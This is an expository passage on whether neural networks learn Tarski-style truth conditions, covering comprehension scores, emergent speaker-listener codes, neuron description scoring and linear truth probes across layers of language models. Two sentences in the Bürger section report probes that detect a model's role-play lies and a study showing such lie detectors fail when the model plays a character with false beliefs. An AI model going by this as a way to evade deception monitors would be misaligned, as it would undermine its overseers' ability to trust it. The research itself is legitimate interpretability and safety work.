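His network reads a sentence word by word and is trained to produce 150 numbers close to the vector for the situation described. He trained ten copies of the network on 290 of the language's 328 sentences and held out the other 38. Of these, 22 were rewordings of training sentences, such as "Bob is outside and tired" for "Bob is tired and outside". The other 16 described new situations, in which someone played with the dog inside or played hide-and-seek outside.

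The comprehension score for a sentence that describes situation p is

(belief in p given the output − prior belief in p) / (belief in p given the correct vector − prior belief in p).

A perfect output scores 1, and an output that doesn't change belief in p scores 0. Frank counted a sentence as misunderstood if its score was negative.

| Sentences | Average score | Misunderstood | First clause misunderstood |
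|---|---|---|---|
| training | 0.27 | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| new wording, old situation | 0.24 | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| new situation | 0.18 | 0% | 20.6% |

The networks misunderstood none of the new situations as a whole, but they misunderstood the first clause in a fifth of them. This is possible because belief in a conjunction can rise while belief in one half falls. For example, if belief in "inside" falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while belief in "plays with the dog" rises from 0.2 to 0.9, belief in both together could rise from 0.02 to 0.35. The low averages mean the outputs usually pointed in the right direction but remained far from the correct vectors, even for sentences in the training set.

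### Which new sentences networks interpret correctly

*Connectionist semantic systematicity* (Frank, Haselager and van Rooij, 2009) presented a model of this type as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model does not implement a symbol system. Its world has three people, Charlie, Heidi and Sophia, and 44 basic events, or atomic propositions. The vectors come from 25,000 sampled situations and are again compressed to 150 numbers each.

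Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker reversed the task in this world. Their network receives the probability of each of the 44 events in a situation and writes a sentence. For situations absent from training, its sentence exactly matched a correct description in 84 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the type of sentence. About 40 per cent of the errors they inspected left something out. For example, the network wrote "a girl plays with a doll inside" where the expected sentence named Heidi. This is a mistake under exact matching, but the sentence is true whenever Heidi plays with a doll inside.

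Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2025), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied comprehension again with harder tests. They trained networks on about 6,500 sentences from the 2009 world, with the 150 numbers as targets, and withheld four groups of sentences.

| Test | Example of what they withheld | Is its truth condition in the training data? |
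|---|---|---|
| Word | "Charlie plays soccer" | yes |
| Sentence | "Charlie beats Heidi" | yes |
| Complex event | chess played outside | no, only those of its two parts |
| Basic event | Charlie playing with the doll | no |

Charlie is the only boy, so "the boy plays football" has the same truth condition as "Charlie plays soccer". A network can pass the first test by treating synonyms alike, but to pass the second it must learn that replacing "beats" with "loses to" swaps the winner and the loser. To check that the results did not depend on which sentences were withheld, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil trained other networks on a complementary split, which, for instance, withheld sentences about playing chess inside and included sentences about playing it outside.

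Brasoveanu and Dotlačil also addressed a weakness in the comprehension score. Suppose each of the three people has a 0.2 probability of winning, and a network extracts from "Charlie beats Heidi" only that somebody wins. The probability that Charlie wins rises to 1/3. Their version of the score divides a rise by the largest rise possible, which gives (1/3 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.17. This score is positive, so the network has understood the sentence by Frank's criterion. But the probability that Heidi wins also rises to 1/3 and gets the same score. They therefore subtract the score for competing events, such as Heidi's winning, from the score for the event described. Here the difference is 0, which is the right result because the network hasn't extracted who won.

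For the full study, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2026) trained 140 networks across seven architectures. Architectures of similar size did about equally well on the easier tests. On the hardest, the basic-event test, two types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, did significantly better than transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Both have gates, which control how much a network retains from one word to the next, and a recurrent network without gates did not have this advantage. Sentences with more modifiers were also harder. The networks in the 2025 version had only about 66,000 adjustable weights, so the comparison isn't a reliable guide to how large transformers behave.

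The basic-event test is hard because the truth definition behind the vectors has rules for "not" and "and" but does not divide the 44 atomic propositions into parts. "Charlie plays with the doll" is one of these propositions, and it has no separate part for Charlie or for the doll. A network that has never received this proposition's vector cannot compute it from the others by rule. It can only estimate the vector from statistical similarities, such as those between Charlie's situations with other toys and other people's situations with the doll. In the complex-event test, by contrast, the vectors for "chess" and "outside" both occur in training, and multiplying them gives the target.

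Brasoveanu and Dotlačil tried to supply the missing parts by extending each target with 150 numbers about the people and things in the sentence. They scored only the original 150 numbers, and most architectures did significantly better on the basic-event test. This fits Tarski's reason for working with satisfaction, which relates formulas to objects and not just to whole situations.

The target vectors can be inaccurate. In *Distributed Situation Models*, Brasoveanu (2026) shows that earlier implementations systematically underestimate probabilistic inferences because they sample situations sequentially. He proposes listing the consistent situations first and then drawing 250,000 samples from them. A network trained on the older vectors could match them perfectly and still give the wrong probability that, for example, Charlie is outside.

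Unlimited recursion made Tarski's clauses necessary, but none of these worlds tests it. *On learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (2018) does, using four people and four nouns, "child", "parent", "friend" and "enemy". In each randomly generated world, every noun maps each person to exactly one person. The network has to name the person denoted by an expression like "Ann's child's enemy". There are 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 expressions containing five nouns, but only four possible answers, so guessing is right about a quarter of the time.

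Recurrent networks generalised to longer expressions only when they had plenty of data, a careful progression from short to long expressions, and a word order that let them compute from left to right. Although the truth definition treats "Ann's child's enemy" and "the enemy of the child of Ann" alike, the network can process the first by finding Ann's child and then that person's enemy, remembering only one person at a time. In the second, it has to remember both nouns until it reaches the name.

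### Messages that networks invented

In all these experiments the designer decides in advance which vector is correct for each sentence. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, studied a code that nobody had designed. They trained two connected networks on a game in which a speaker sees up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and a listener sees the same objects without the marks. The speaker sends a message of 64 numbers, which the listener uses to decide whether each object is a target. The networks learned to play almost perfectly without ever receiving any language, and Andreas and Klein wanted to know what the messages meant.

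Andreas and Klein compared the messages with phrases that people had written for the same scenes, each with a logical formula for its meaning. Comparing a message with a phrase only in the original scene would reveal little, because phrases with different meanings can pick out the same objects. If the scene contains two blue triangles and a red square, and the triangles are the targets, then "blue", "triangles" and "everything except the square" are all correct. A scene with a blue circle would distinguish the first two. They therefore kept the message fixed, gave the listener network many other scenes, and recorded which objects it picked. They evaluated the human phrase in the same scenes, since a message and a phrase with the same meaning must agree on every object.

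They compared the listener's choices with predictions from random choice, from a literal reading that accepts only exact copies of the original targets, and from the most common human phrase.

| Prediction | Single objects | Whole scenes | All scenes for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| literal | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| human phrase | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The figure for single objects is less impressive than it looks, because the literal reading already scores 0.74. The last column is better evidence, since about a third of the messages agreed with the human phrase on every object in every scene tried, seven times as many as agreed with the literal reading. The other messages are not necessarily defective, because a message that picks out the blue things solves the original scene as well as a phrase about triangles does.

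With this method, the listener network's behavior determines which of two equally simple readings of a vector is right, a question that tensor products left open. A message applies to an object if the listener network picks that object when it receives the message, so the base clause describes how a later part of the system uses the vector. The sampled scenes still limit the translation into English, because they cannot distinguish two phrases that apply to the same objects in every scene.

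Andreas and Klein then looked for composition clauses. For negation, they collected pairs of messages that matched a phrase and its negation, such as "green" and "not green", and computed the single 64-by-64 matrix N that best turned the first message of each pair into the second. They applied N to messages from new scenes and checked whether the listener network picked the complement. For "and" and "or", they looked for a matrix M for which Mf + Mf′ approximates the message for the combination of messages f and f′.

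| Operation | Single objects | Whole scenes | All scenes for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.97 (0.50) | 0.81 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.03) |
| or | 0.92 (0.58) | 0.54 (0.09) | 0.19 (0.01) |
| and | 0.90 (0.81) | 0.56 (0.19) | 0.37 (0.01) |

Negation works well, although nothing in the training required it to correspond to one matrix. "And" and "or" work less well, and some error was probably unavoidable. "Blue and blue" means the same as "blue", so if messages with the same meaning were always the same vector, Mf + Mf would have to equal f for every message f, and M could only halve each message. "Blue and round" would then be the midpoint between "blue" and "round", and by the same argument so would "blue or round". Both operations can therefore be exact sums only if different vectors can have the same meaning.

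Andreas and Klein did not test applying one operation after another, as in "not (blue or round)". A recursive definition has to allow this to any depth, and small errors could accumulate. Even so, N resembles Tarski's clause for negation, since the messages correspond to formulas with a free variable, such as "x is blue".

### Scoring a description of a neuron

A single neuron also picks things out, because it is active on some inputs and not others. A researcher can describe it with a label, such as "mentions a French city", or with a logical formula that joins several labels by "and", "or" and "not". The usual measure of fit is the overlap score, also called intersection over union, which is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

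Suppose a neuron is active on 40 of 1,000 sentences. The description "mentions a French city" is true of 60 sentences, and the neuron is active on 30 of those. The neuron is active, the description is true, or both, for 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 sentences, so the overlap score is 30/70, or 0.43. A search program can then try longer formulas and keep those that score higher.

| Formula | Covers | Covers and neuron active | Overlap |
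|---|---|---|---|
| French city | 60 | 30 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| French city and not sport | 36 | 28 | 28/48 = 0.58 |
| (French city and not sport) or Geneva | 40 | 32 | 32/48 = 0.67 |

The formula in the last row has a recursive structure, and Tarski's clauses determine which sentences satisfy it. But that structure belongs to the description, and the search would find the same formula even if the network had no separate units for "French city", "sport" and "Geneva" and never combined anything. Longer formulas also fit more easily. With enough labels, the program could join descriptions of all 40 sentences with "or" and get an overlap of 1, but that formula would only list the sentences and would probably fail on the next thousand.

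*Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen 2021) defines what it means for a group of neurons to denote a property, where a property is the set of inputs that have it. The definition uses a second model, the observer, which is trained to decide from the neurons' activations alone whether an input has the property. The neurons denote the property with threshold t if the observer's performance exceeds t. The observer can be a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, or another neural network.

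Allen tested the definition on a network that had learned from more than 600,000 chess positions to predict which piece a human expert would move. The network was right on 37 per cent of new positions. He trained observers for three properties that the network had not been trained to identify: whether White has a material advantage (more valuable pieces), whether White is in check, and whether White has enough material to win. He reports that each of two neurons, on its own, denotes material advantage with threshold 0.86.

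The threshold is an F1 score, which is twice the number of positions where the observer correctly answers "yes", divided by the number of positions that have the property plus the number where the observer answers "yes". White has a material advantage in 76 per cent of the positions, so an observer that ignored the neurons and always answered "yes" would also score 0.86 (2 × 76 / (76 + 100)). Its accuracy would be 76 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the linear observer with access to every neuron. Because the definition does not exclude this case, even a neuron that never activates denotes material advantage at a threshold of 0.85.

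Check has the opposite imbalance, since White is in check in only 4.7 per cent of the positions. The linear observer is 95 per cent accurate, but so is always outputting "no". The linear observer's F1 score is 0.09, the same as for always outputting "yes".

The more complex observers provide better evidence. A convolutional network that received all the activations classified material advantage correctly in 81 per cent of new positions, and its F1 score for check was 0.15. The activations therefore contain some information about both properties. However, a complex observer may compute much of the answer itself. If the activations preserved the whole board, a sufficiently powerful observer could reconstruct it and add up the pieces, even if the chess network never did so.

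A neuron can also overlap heavily with an unrelated description if the property described is common. Allen found that the median neuron was active on about 72 per cent of positions. If such a neuron were unrelated to material advantage, which is present in 76 per cent of positions, the two would occur together in about 55 per cent of positions and at least one would occur in 93 per cent, giving an overlap of 0.59. An overlap score is therefore informative only when compared with the score that an unrelated neuron, active equally often, would get.

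### Features and English descriptions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also describe directions in activation space that combine many neurons. One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight in the sum is the feature's activation.

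Describing a feature with a logical formula requires labeled inputs, but no fixed list of labels covers everything that people write about. For language models, researchers therefore often have another language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a short English description. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The description scores well if the predictions are right. Since the description is based on the strongest activations, the test should also include passages that activate the feature weakly.

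The choice of test passages can greatly change a description's score. Suppose a feature responds only to cities on the Rhône, but its description is "mentions a city". The feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and a judge using this description correctly identifies 90 per cent of the active passages and 90 per cent of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, the description is 90 per cent accurate. On the full collection, it covers 90 of the active passages but also 9,990 inactive ones. The overlap, meaning the passages that are both active and covered divided by those that are either, is 90/10,090, or less than 0.01.

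The opposite error, a high overlap with the wrong condition, is harder to notice. Suppose a chess neuron is active exactly when White has more pieces than Black. In a test set of 1,000 positions, White has more pieces in 500, a material advantage in 500, and both in 480. "White has a material advantage" then overlaps with the neuron by 480/520, or 0.92, although it is the wrong description. If White gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop from an even position, White has more pieces but less material. Such exchanges are uncommon, so another thousand positions from ordinary games would give about the same score.

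To find the error, a researcher has to think of the right rival description and compose positions in which the two descriptions disagree. This method does not depend on a high score. Andreas and Klein did something similar when they moved a message to new scenes.

Even a perfect description would give the neuron a satisfaction condition, like that of "x is French", and not a truth condition. In chess, x could be the position that the network is processing, but for a feature that picks out French cities in text, x could be the passage, the city mentioned in it or the claim made about that city.

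Suppose the feature is active whenever a passage mentions a French city. It should then be active on "Lyon is in France", "Lyon is in Germany" and "Lyon is not in France". Its activation is correct each time, even though only the first sentence is true. Adding a second feature doesn't solve the problem, because a set of active features doesn't show which properties belong to the same thing, a confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn identified. A passage about Lyon and Rome activates both "French city" and "capital", as does one about Paris. To separate "Lyon is in France" from "Lyon is in Germany", a direction would have to respond to what the whole statement claims about Lyon. Researchers have looked for such truth directions in language models.

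## Truth probes in language models: negation, conjunction and counting

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the activation vector for a statement and returns a score, which should be high if the statement is true and low if it is false. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and its weights define a truth direction. Researchers have found such directions in many language models, but the probes fail on some statements. Many of these statements contain "not" or require counting, although Tarski's composition clauses handle both easily.

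### Training a probe

A language model splits a statement into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector for each token at each layer. A token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "The city of Lyon is in France.", only the full stop's vector can reflect the whole statement. A researcher collects this vector from one layer for several hundred statements labeled "true" or "false". The simplest probe, the difference of means, is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. The probe scores a new statement by multiplying the statement's vector by this difference, entry by entry, and adding the products. Logistic regression, a common alternative, adjusts the probe's entries step by step until the scores fit the labels.

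The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if every false statement scores above every true one.

The direction could be an artefact of training the probe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) by training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC of 1. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the direction depends on what the model learned. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues describe one way a model could learn it. In their training text, statements tend to appear near others with the same truth value, so separating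 true from false helps a model predict what comes next. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones.

A probe can take the form Tarski required, "x is true if and only if w · (x − m) > 0", where x is an activation vector, w is the list of weights and m is the average training vector. The right-hand side is only arithmetic, so it contains no semantic words. However, when x is the vector for "Lyon is in France", the right-hand side gives a condition on the vector's entries and not on Lyon, so the result isn't a T-sentence. A probe can at most be extensionally correct, meaning that it classifies as true exactly the vectors of true sentences.

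Compound statements are a good test of whether a probe even accepts the right statements as true. A correct classifier must give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and it must accept a conjunction exactly when it accepts both halves. The probe receives a new vector for each statement after the model has processed words such as "not", so any combining is done by the model. Passing the test therefore depends on whether the model has combined the parts by the layer the probe reads, and whether the result lies along the same direction as the truth of simple statements.

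### The first probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with three hidden layers as their probe. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they used two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and took activations from five layers between the middle and the end. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed by learning facts about one topic.

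Almost all of these statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of the probes' accuracy across three late layers.

| Topic | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on negations from the other topic |
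|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 0.18. The actual accuracy was about a third of the way from 0.18 to 0.82, the accuracy expected of a probe that handled negation correctly. In the last column, the probes did little better than guessing even though their training data also included the affirmative version of every negated test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

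One candidate for that feature is how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the model's log probability for affirmative statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negations. A probe for probable text would therefore do well on the affirmative statements but tend to get the negated ones wrong.

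Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements than the earlier studies and first looked for the activations that affect a model's judgment. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether a statement placing Chicago in Canada was true. They then replaced individual activation vectors with the corresponding vectors from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing vectors at the end of the statement made the answer "TRUE" more likely, so they took activations for their probes from there.

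Marks and Tegmark also compared the directions that separate true from false statements in different sets. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for affirmative statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two were roughly at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on other topics, but probes trained only on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the activations might contain both a feature for truth and a feature for close association, such as the one between Beijing and China, and that the association feature's relation to truth reverses when "not" is added.

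### Two components

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. They approximate the activation vector of a statement by

average + τG + τpP,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The average is taken over statements with the same topic and polarity, where polarity means being affirmative or negated. G is the general truth component. P is the polarity-sensitive component, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

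We can use the equation to work out what happens to a difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements. The average true vector is the topic average plus G + P, and the average false vector is the topic average minus G + P, so the probe's weights are 2(G + P). A true negated statement differs from its own average by G − P. Its score, relative to that average, is

2(G + P) · (G − P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²),

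because the cross terms cancel. A false negated statement has the same score with the opposite sign. The probe therefore ranks negated statements in reverse exactly when P is longer than G, whatever the angle between them. The table gives the scores when G is (1, 0) and P is (0, 2), (0, 1) or (0, 0.5).

| Length of P | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
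| 2 | 10 | −10 | −6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Real activations vary around these values, so the AUROC on negated statements is close to 0 only if the variation is small compared with the scores. The three rows correspond to the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers, where the two directions are first opposed, then perpendicular, and then aligned. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the P terms and leaves 2G. The resulting probe ranks both kinds of statement correctly if G and P are close enough to perpendicular.

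The equation also shows what P represents. The product τp is 1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, and −1 otherwise. It is therefore −1 for both the true statement "Lyon is not in Germany" and the false statement "Lyon is in Germany". So P tracks the truth of the statement without "not", while G tracks the truth of the whole statement. An activation vector with both components contains both the input and the output of Tarski's negation clause.

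If a vector had components for P and polarity, they would be enough to define truth for these statements. The vector would be true if and only if its scores for P and polarity had the same sign. This negation clause is stated entirely in terms of activations, but it multiplies two scores, so no single linear probe can express it. A linear probe could therefore fail on negations even if the model had all the necessary information. The clause would cover only one "not" per statement, and P might represent the association between a city and a country instead of the truth of the simpler statement, since the two coincide in these data.

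Bürger and colleagues estimated G and P from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Scores along G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. Along P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The direction learned from affirmative statements alone barely separated true from false negated statements, as in the middle row of the table. Five other models had a similar pair of components.

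They built a classifier that uses G and a separate polarity direction to adjust the threshold. It was 94 per cent accurate on topics left out of training, about the same as logistic regression trained on both polarities. It was also 94 per cent accurate at distinguishing lies from truthful replies in role-play scenarios. However, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

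Truth has at least these two components in the model's activations. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. Adding conjunctions to the probe's training data restored some of its success with conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics, so the activations for these compound statements have some further truth-related structure specific to them.

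### What a high score on "and" establishes

Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements also rank conjunctions and disjunctions well, but these are easier tests than negation. Suppose a model only counted the true halves of a compound. True conjunctions would score 2 and false ones 0 or 1, while true disjunctions would score 1 or 2 and false ones 0. The AUROC would therefore be 1 when each type is tested separately. Yet "Lyon is in France and Rome is in Spain" and "Lyon is in France or Rome is in Spain" would both score 1, although only the second is true.

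AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a correct classifier would need one between 1 and 2 for "and" and between 0 and 1 for "or", and a truth definition has to state when each applies. Bürger and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence because they also measured accuracy. Their classifier, trained only on affirmative and negated statements, was more accurate on conjunctions and disjunctions than logistic regression and one other method.

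Another limitation is that the test on their disjunctions cannot distinguish ordinary "or" from "one or the other but not both", because the two halves are never both true. A typical disjunction states that the city of Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam, and a city can't be in both countries.

### Nine tasks across the layers

Most of these studies tested probes at one layer chosen in advance. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of two Llama models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a smaller one) and two Gemma 2 models. They used nine tasks, each with 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. They trained on 70 per cent of each set and tested on the rest.

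| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| simple fact | The city of Lyon is in France. |
| negation | The city of Lyon is not in Germany. |
| conjunction | It is the case both that Lyon is in France and that Rome is in Italy. |
| count, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Lyon. |
| count, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Rome, Paris, Athens, Lyon, Munich. |
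| double count, six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France and 1 in Italy: Rome, Paris, Athens, Lyon, Munich, Boston. |
| one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From the early or middle layers onward, probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for the first four tasks. For longer counts and arithmetic, truth became detectable only in later layers.

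The probe for simple facts was nearly perfect on its own task from layer 4 onward. But its AUROC on negations was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false negation above almost every true one. The same kind of probe ranked negations correctly from the middle layers onward.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of the two components explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive component explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. If the components are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, so P is about twice as long as G, as in the first row of the table of scores. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general component was larger. Their probes use logistic regression, so the derivation for difference-of-means probes need not apply exactly, but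 it predicts the reversal, the crossover and the recovery in the right order.

These shares also explain why Bürger and colleagues, who analysed layer 12 of a closely related model, found two components of similar importance. The components swap rank at about that layer. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but polarity alone can't separate true from false affirmative statements, because they all have the same polarity. An early probe must therefore respond to something like the truth of the statement without its "not", or the association between the city and the country.

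### Where counting breaks the direction

Tarski's clauses for "not", "and" and "or" are enough to determine the truth value of "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France". For five cities, there are ten ways to choose the two that are in France, so the statement is equivalent to a disjunction of ten conjunctions, each of which affirms two simple statements and negates the other three.

The probes transferred poorly between counts of different lengths. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts of five, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on counts of five reached 0.82. The activations contain information about whether the longer counts are correct, but the direction learned from the shorter ones barely captures it. Given a true and a false statement, even the better probe ranks the false one higher nearly one time in five,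 so the failure may be partly due to the model's difficulty with counting.

Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three and four cities. When they trained and tested on lists of the same length, the AUROC fell from about 1 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, and changed little for four. For two cities, "exactly 2" means the same as "both", so a model can use whatever it uses for conjunction, and a threshold on the number of true parts would be enough. For three cities, "exactly 2" is false if only one city qualifies and also if all three do. No single threshold on that number separates the true cases from the false ones, which may be why the AUROC drops at three.

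Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe trained on one operation did well on new equations of the same type, considerably worse on two operations and worse still on three. Even after training on two operations, the AUROC on three remained below 0.65. The false equations differ from the correct result by at most 10, so a model can't reject them by a rough estimate of size. The one-operation probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 across simple facts, negations and conjunctions, so it transferred better to statements about geography than to equations with two operations.

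### The same statement with an instruction

All these results come from statements presented on their own. Poulis and colleagues repeated the tests with a question before each statement, such as whether it was correct, and the cue "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The new directions were similar across different wordings of the question.

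Four random words in place of the question also changed the directions, but by less. With the question but without the cue, the directions were close to those for statements on their own.

Instructions improved some transfers. The probe for two arithmetic operations transferred poorly to the three factual tasks without instructions, but averaged 0.96 on them with instructions. Transfer to the longer counts remained poor. So a probe defines, at best, something like "true at layer 25 for statements without an instruction". Tarski defined truth separately for each language, and a separate definition for each layer and type of prompt would have the same form. But he could write one definition for all the sentences of a language, whereas the probes for short and long counts differ even within layer 25.

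Poulis and colleagues point out that the harder statements are also longer, so length could account for some of the failures. They examined only the final token and used only linear probes, which would miss truth represented nonlinearly or spread over several tokens. They also did not compare the probes with the models' answers. The probes failed to transfer to the harder counts in all four models, which have at most about nine billion weights, but larger models and models trained to reason step by step may differ.

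### Differences between models

Bao and colleagues question the assumption that failures on negations are caused by the probe. In eight models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negations. They counted a transfer as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
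| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, different kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. Bao and colleagues infer that consistency across negation is a property of the model. This is plausible, but they used only one layer per model, choosing the one where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the variation within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12 as well (counting from 0), close to where the two components change places. Probes at a later layer might have succeeded on more topics. The trend across models could therefore reflect how early a model combines "not" with the rest of the statement, as well as whether it does so at all.

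Their standard for success is also lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite ranking 45 per cent of pairs wrongly. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative and negated statements passed on conjunctions and disjunctions for all six topics, but scored lower on disjunctions for three of them.

A test on trivia questions gives a better idea of the probe's extension outside simple templates. Bao and colleagues used the probe to filter the model's own answers, of which 55 per cent were correct. It accepted 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93 per cent of the correct answers and about 65 per cent of the incorrect ones. The probe is useful as a filter, but as a definition of "true" it would count most of the incorrect answers as true.

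### Truth in the activations and not in the answer

A model may have information about a negated statement that does not affect its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models, which are trained to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which are trained further, partly on example conversations, to be useful assistants. He tested them on 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, asking whether each statement was true or false and scoring the answer by how much more probable "True" was than "False". He also trained probes at two thirds of each model's depth, on the activations from which the model produces its answer.

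The table converts his results to AUROC. The first column is for probes trained on other negated statements.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

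The Apertus base model usually gave "True" a higher score for a false negation than for a true one, although a probe could separate the two perfectly. The Gemma base models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 answered correctly before post-training.

Laubrock also tested probes trained on affirmative statements. Their AUROC on negations was about 0.18 in the base version of OLMo 2 and 0.16 in that of Apertus. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it rose to about 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus. The two-component equation would predict this change if P was longer than G in the base models and shorter afterwards. The recovery in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not generalise to every model, because the probes still gave reversed scores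 at two thirds of the depth of these two base models.

Laubrock copied activations from post-trained models into base models to find where post-training had changed the treatment of negation. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement's own words at layer 12 closed 82 per cent of the gap in performance. In Apertus, the same copying never closed more than 23 per cent, and most of the improvement came from activations for the words after the statement, which instructed the model to answer. The result was similar when the question came after the statement, so OLMo 2 had learned to process a negated statement differently before the question appeared. The two models may therefore carry out the counterpart of Tarski's negation clause at different points in the text, and a probe at only one of those points could miss it.

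This also affects how we check an interpretation of a model's activations. The perfect probe for Apertus would do well if we tested it against the labels and badly if we tested it against the model's answers. The labels are the right standard for whether the probe has the extension of "true", but they don't determine whether the base model uses the probe's direction as truth, and the model's answers are evidence that it doesn't.

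### How far the composition clauses extend

The evidence is strongest for negation. In all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, a direction learned from simple statements about cities also ranked negations correctly in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores for negations changed from reversed to correct around layers 10 to 16. In some base models they were still reversed after that, so no single rule holds for all layers and models. Transfer to conjunctions was also good in the same later layers, but mainly on a measure that counting the true halves would also satisfy. Transfer failed for counts of more than two cities and for arithmetic with more than one operation.

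A recursive definition must also apply its clauses to their own results. These studies negate simple statements and join affirmative ones, so they leave out sentences such as "It is not the case that Lyon is in France and Rome is in Spain" and "It is not the case that Lyon is not in France". The double negation would be an especially useful test because a model that had learned to reverse its classification once whenever "not" appears would classify every negation in these datasets correctly, but would classify this sentence as false.

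## What property a truth probe detects

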